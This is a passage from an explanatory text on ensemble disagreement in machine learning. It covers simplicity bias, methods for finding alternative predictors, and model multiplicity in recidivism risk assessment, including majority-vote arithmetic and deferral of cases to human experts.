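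The match between the two lines appears to be specific to neural networks. For other models, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, agreement sometimes followed a line, but its slope and intercept differed from those of the accuracy line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies the method to large pretrained models, whose accuracy also follows a line on several image and question-answering distribution shifts.

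### When every network uses the same shortcut

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) reports experiments in which networks relied entirely on the easiest cue in the data, although other cues would have worked just as well. The artificial inputs contain several numbers, each of which is enough to identify the class. For one number, a single threshold separates the two classes. For each of the others, the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs several thresholds.

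After training, Shah and colleagues scrambled parts of the input to find out which numbers the networks used. They measured performance by the AUC, which is 1.0 for a perfect ranking of the two classes and 0.5 for guessing:

| What they scrambled | AUC |
|---|---|
| The one simple number | 0.5 |
| All the complex numbers | 1.0 |

The networks ignored every input number with a complex pattern. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks and for several optimisers, and adding more such numbers didn't help. In a second dataset, the simplest number had five bands and the others had seven. The networks relied on the five-band number, so they can learn a five-band pattern but don't when an easier one is available.

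If the simple number stopped being reliable in deployment, all these networks would keep relying on it. They would agree and perform no better than chance, even though the input still contained several perfect cues. Adding more such networks to the average wouldn't help because, by the ambiguity decomposition, averaging gives a gain only where members differ.

It is less clear how far this carries over to ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations use partly artificial datasets, such as handwritten digits joined to photographs, because it is hard to define a "feature" in natural images. They rigorously define simplicity bias and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. The bias is not always total in practice. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models relied on word overlap to very different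 degrees on some kinds of sentence, so an ensemble would have given some warning on those sentences.

### Searching for the predictors that seeds miss

If ordinary seeds all return the same shortcut, a developer can try to make the networks differ. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee and colleagues do this with unlabelled examples from the new setting, in two stages:

1. **Diversify.** Train several output heads (final layers that each make their own prediction) to fit the labelled training data while giving different predictions on the unlabelled examples.
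2. **Disambiguate.** Use a few labels from the new setting to choose the best head.

The two-sensor problem shows why this can work. Two heads with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both fit the training data. On an unlabelled reading of (1, 0), the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 0, so a label for that reading rules out at least one of them. If the sensors also agreed on every unlabelled example, the method could not find heads that fit the training data but gave different outputs on those examples.

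Lee and colleagues report substantially better performance than earlier methods when the training data are consistent with many different predictors, and they describe the extra data as a modest requirement. That is true for a hospital that has already installed its new camera, but for a shift that nobody has seen yet, the data don't exist. The labels are also essential, because training the heads to differ produces candidates without showing which one is right.

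In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) look for alternative predictors without retraining. Around a trained network, the training loss hardly changes along some directions in weight space. If moving the weights along these directions would change the prediction on a new input, the training data don't determine that prediction. Madras and colleagues find the directions from the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and measure how much of the prediction's gradient lies along them.

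For the two sensors, the calculation is short. The loss depends only on w1 + w2, so the flat direction is (1, −1)/√2. The gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights is the input itself, (x1, x2), and its component along the flat direction has size

|x1 − x2| / √2.

This is 0 when the sensors agree and about 0.71 for the input (1, 0). The standard deviation of the predictions from many random seeds was also 0.71, so one trained model gives the same warning as a large ensemble. It does so even if the pipeline always starts from zero, in which case retrained models would be identical. Parameter changes along an exact symmetry don't trigger the warning, because they leave every prediction unchanged.

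In experiments, Madras and colleagues used the method to detect unfamiliar inputs and misleading correlations, and to choose which examples to label next. Its main limitation is that it considers only small changes to one trained network, so it can miss a predictor that lies across a loss barrier and uses a quite different strategy, as some fine-tuned language models do.

Yunis tested several ways to make the members of an ensemble learn different features. One, a form of projected gradient descent that trains networks in successive rounds, overcame misleading correlations in simple settings, and later networks held more of the information that earlier ones had neglected. But when he trained new linear classifiers on the networks' features for shifted image data, these ensembles did no better than ordinary ones from random seeds.

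A second method beat random ensembles by a substantial margin on the same kind of image test. It encouraged members to represent the examples differently, as measured by centred kernel alignment, which compares two networks by which examples each represents as similar.

In language modelling, Yunis tried many variants of this method and measured the loss on text from a different distribution. None beat an ensemble trained from different random seeds, and neither did penalising members for making similar predictions or giving extra weight to particular tokens in training. Random seeds are therefore a stronger baseline than the experiments on simplicity bias suggest. His results don't establish why, but forced diversity may help most when a simple cue hides other useful ones, and ordinary text may not have that structure.

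### Decisions about people

Disagreement between models matters to the person whose case a model decides, even when the model's overall accuracy is as high as one could hope for. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess whether inmates will reoffend. They collected records of about 17,500 releases, 39% of which ended in a return to prison for a new offence, and searched for simple scoring rules with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups.

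Singh and Castillo proved a lower limit on how often models in a set of equally good models must agree, on average. In a task this noisy, the worst case can be severe. By Marx and colleagues' argument, two models that are each wrong about 30% of people could disagree about 60% of them. The models Singh and Castillo found agreed substantially more often than in the worst case, although their coefficients differed. A large set of equally good models therefore doesn't imply that most individual predictions are arbitrary. The result is more reassuring because the models came from a deliberate search, which can reach models that retraining with different seeds would not.

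When the models still disagree about an inmate, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk that any of them assigns. This rule is simple and favours the inmate, but it also gives lower scores to some people who go on to reoffend. Adding models to the set can lower scores further but never raise them, so how many to include is as much a policy decision as a technical one.

Averaging is the more common remedy, and it can make a decision repeatable without making it correct. Suppose 55% of the networks a pipeline could return would label a certain person high-risk, and the ensemble decides by majority vote:

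| Networks in the ensemble | Chance that the ensemble labels the person high-risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

With five networks, the result is still close to a coin toss, and two such ensembles would disagree almost half the time. With a thousand, the result is stable, but the extra networks add no new information about the person. If the pipeline is well calibrated, 45% of people with this vote share will not reoffend, and the large ensemble will consistently misclassify all of them.

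Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use an ensemble to decide which cases to send to a human expert. Their rule considers how decisive the ensemble's prediction is and how much each member's prediction changes after a slight change to its internal representation of the input. In tests on language models, the rule let far fewer mistakes through unchecked than the same kind of audit on a single model, and sent moderately more cases to experts. Banerjee and colleagues caution that models can agree and still be "jointly wrong", and that a rule based on consistency may never refer such cases.

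Haghighat and colleagues edited the predictions of equally accurate models to bring them closer together. When two models disagreed, the researchers corrected the one that did worse on labelled validation data, which often removed nearly all the disagreement. This could not fix a bias that all the models shared, so they added a separate correction that compares each model's predictions with the true labels of similar validation cases. Such labels are often unavailable for a new hospital or population, and the correction doesn't work without them.
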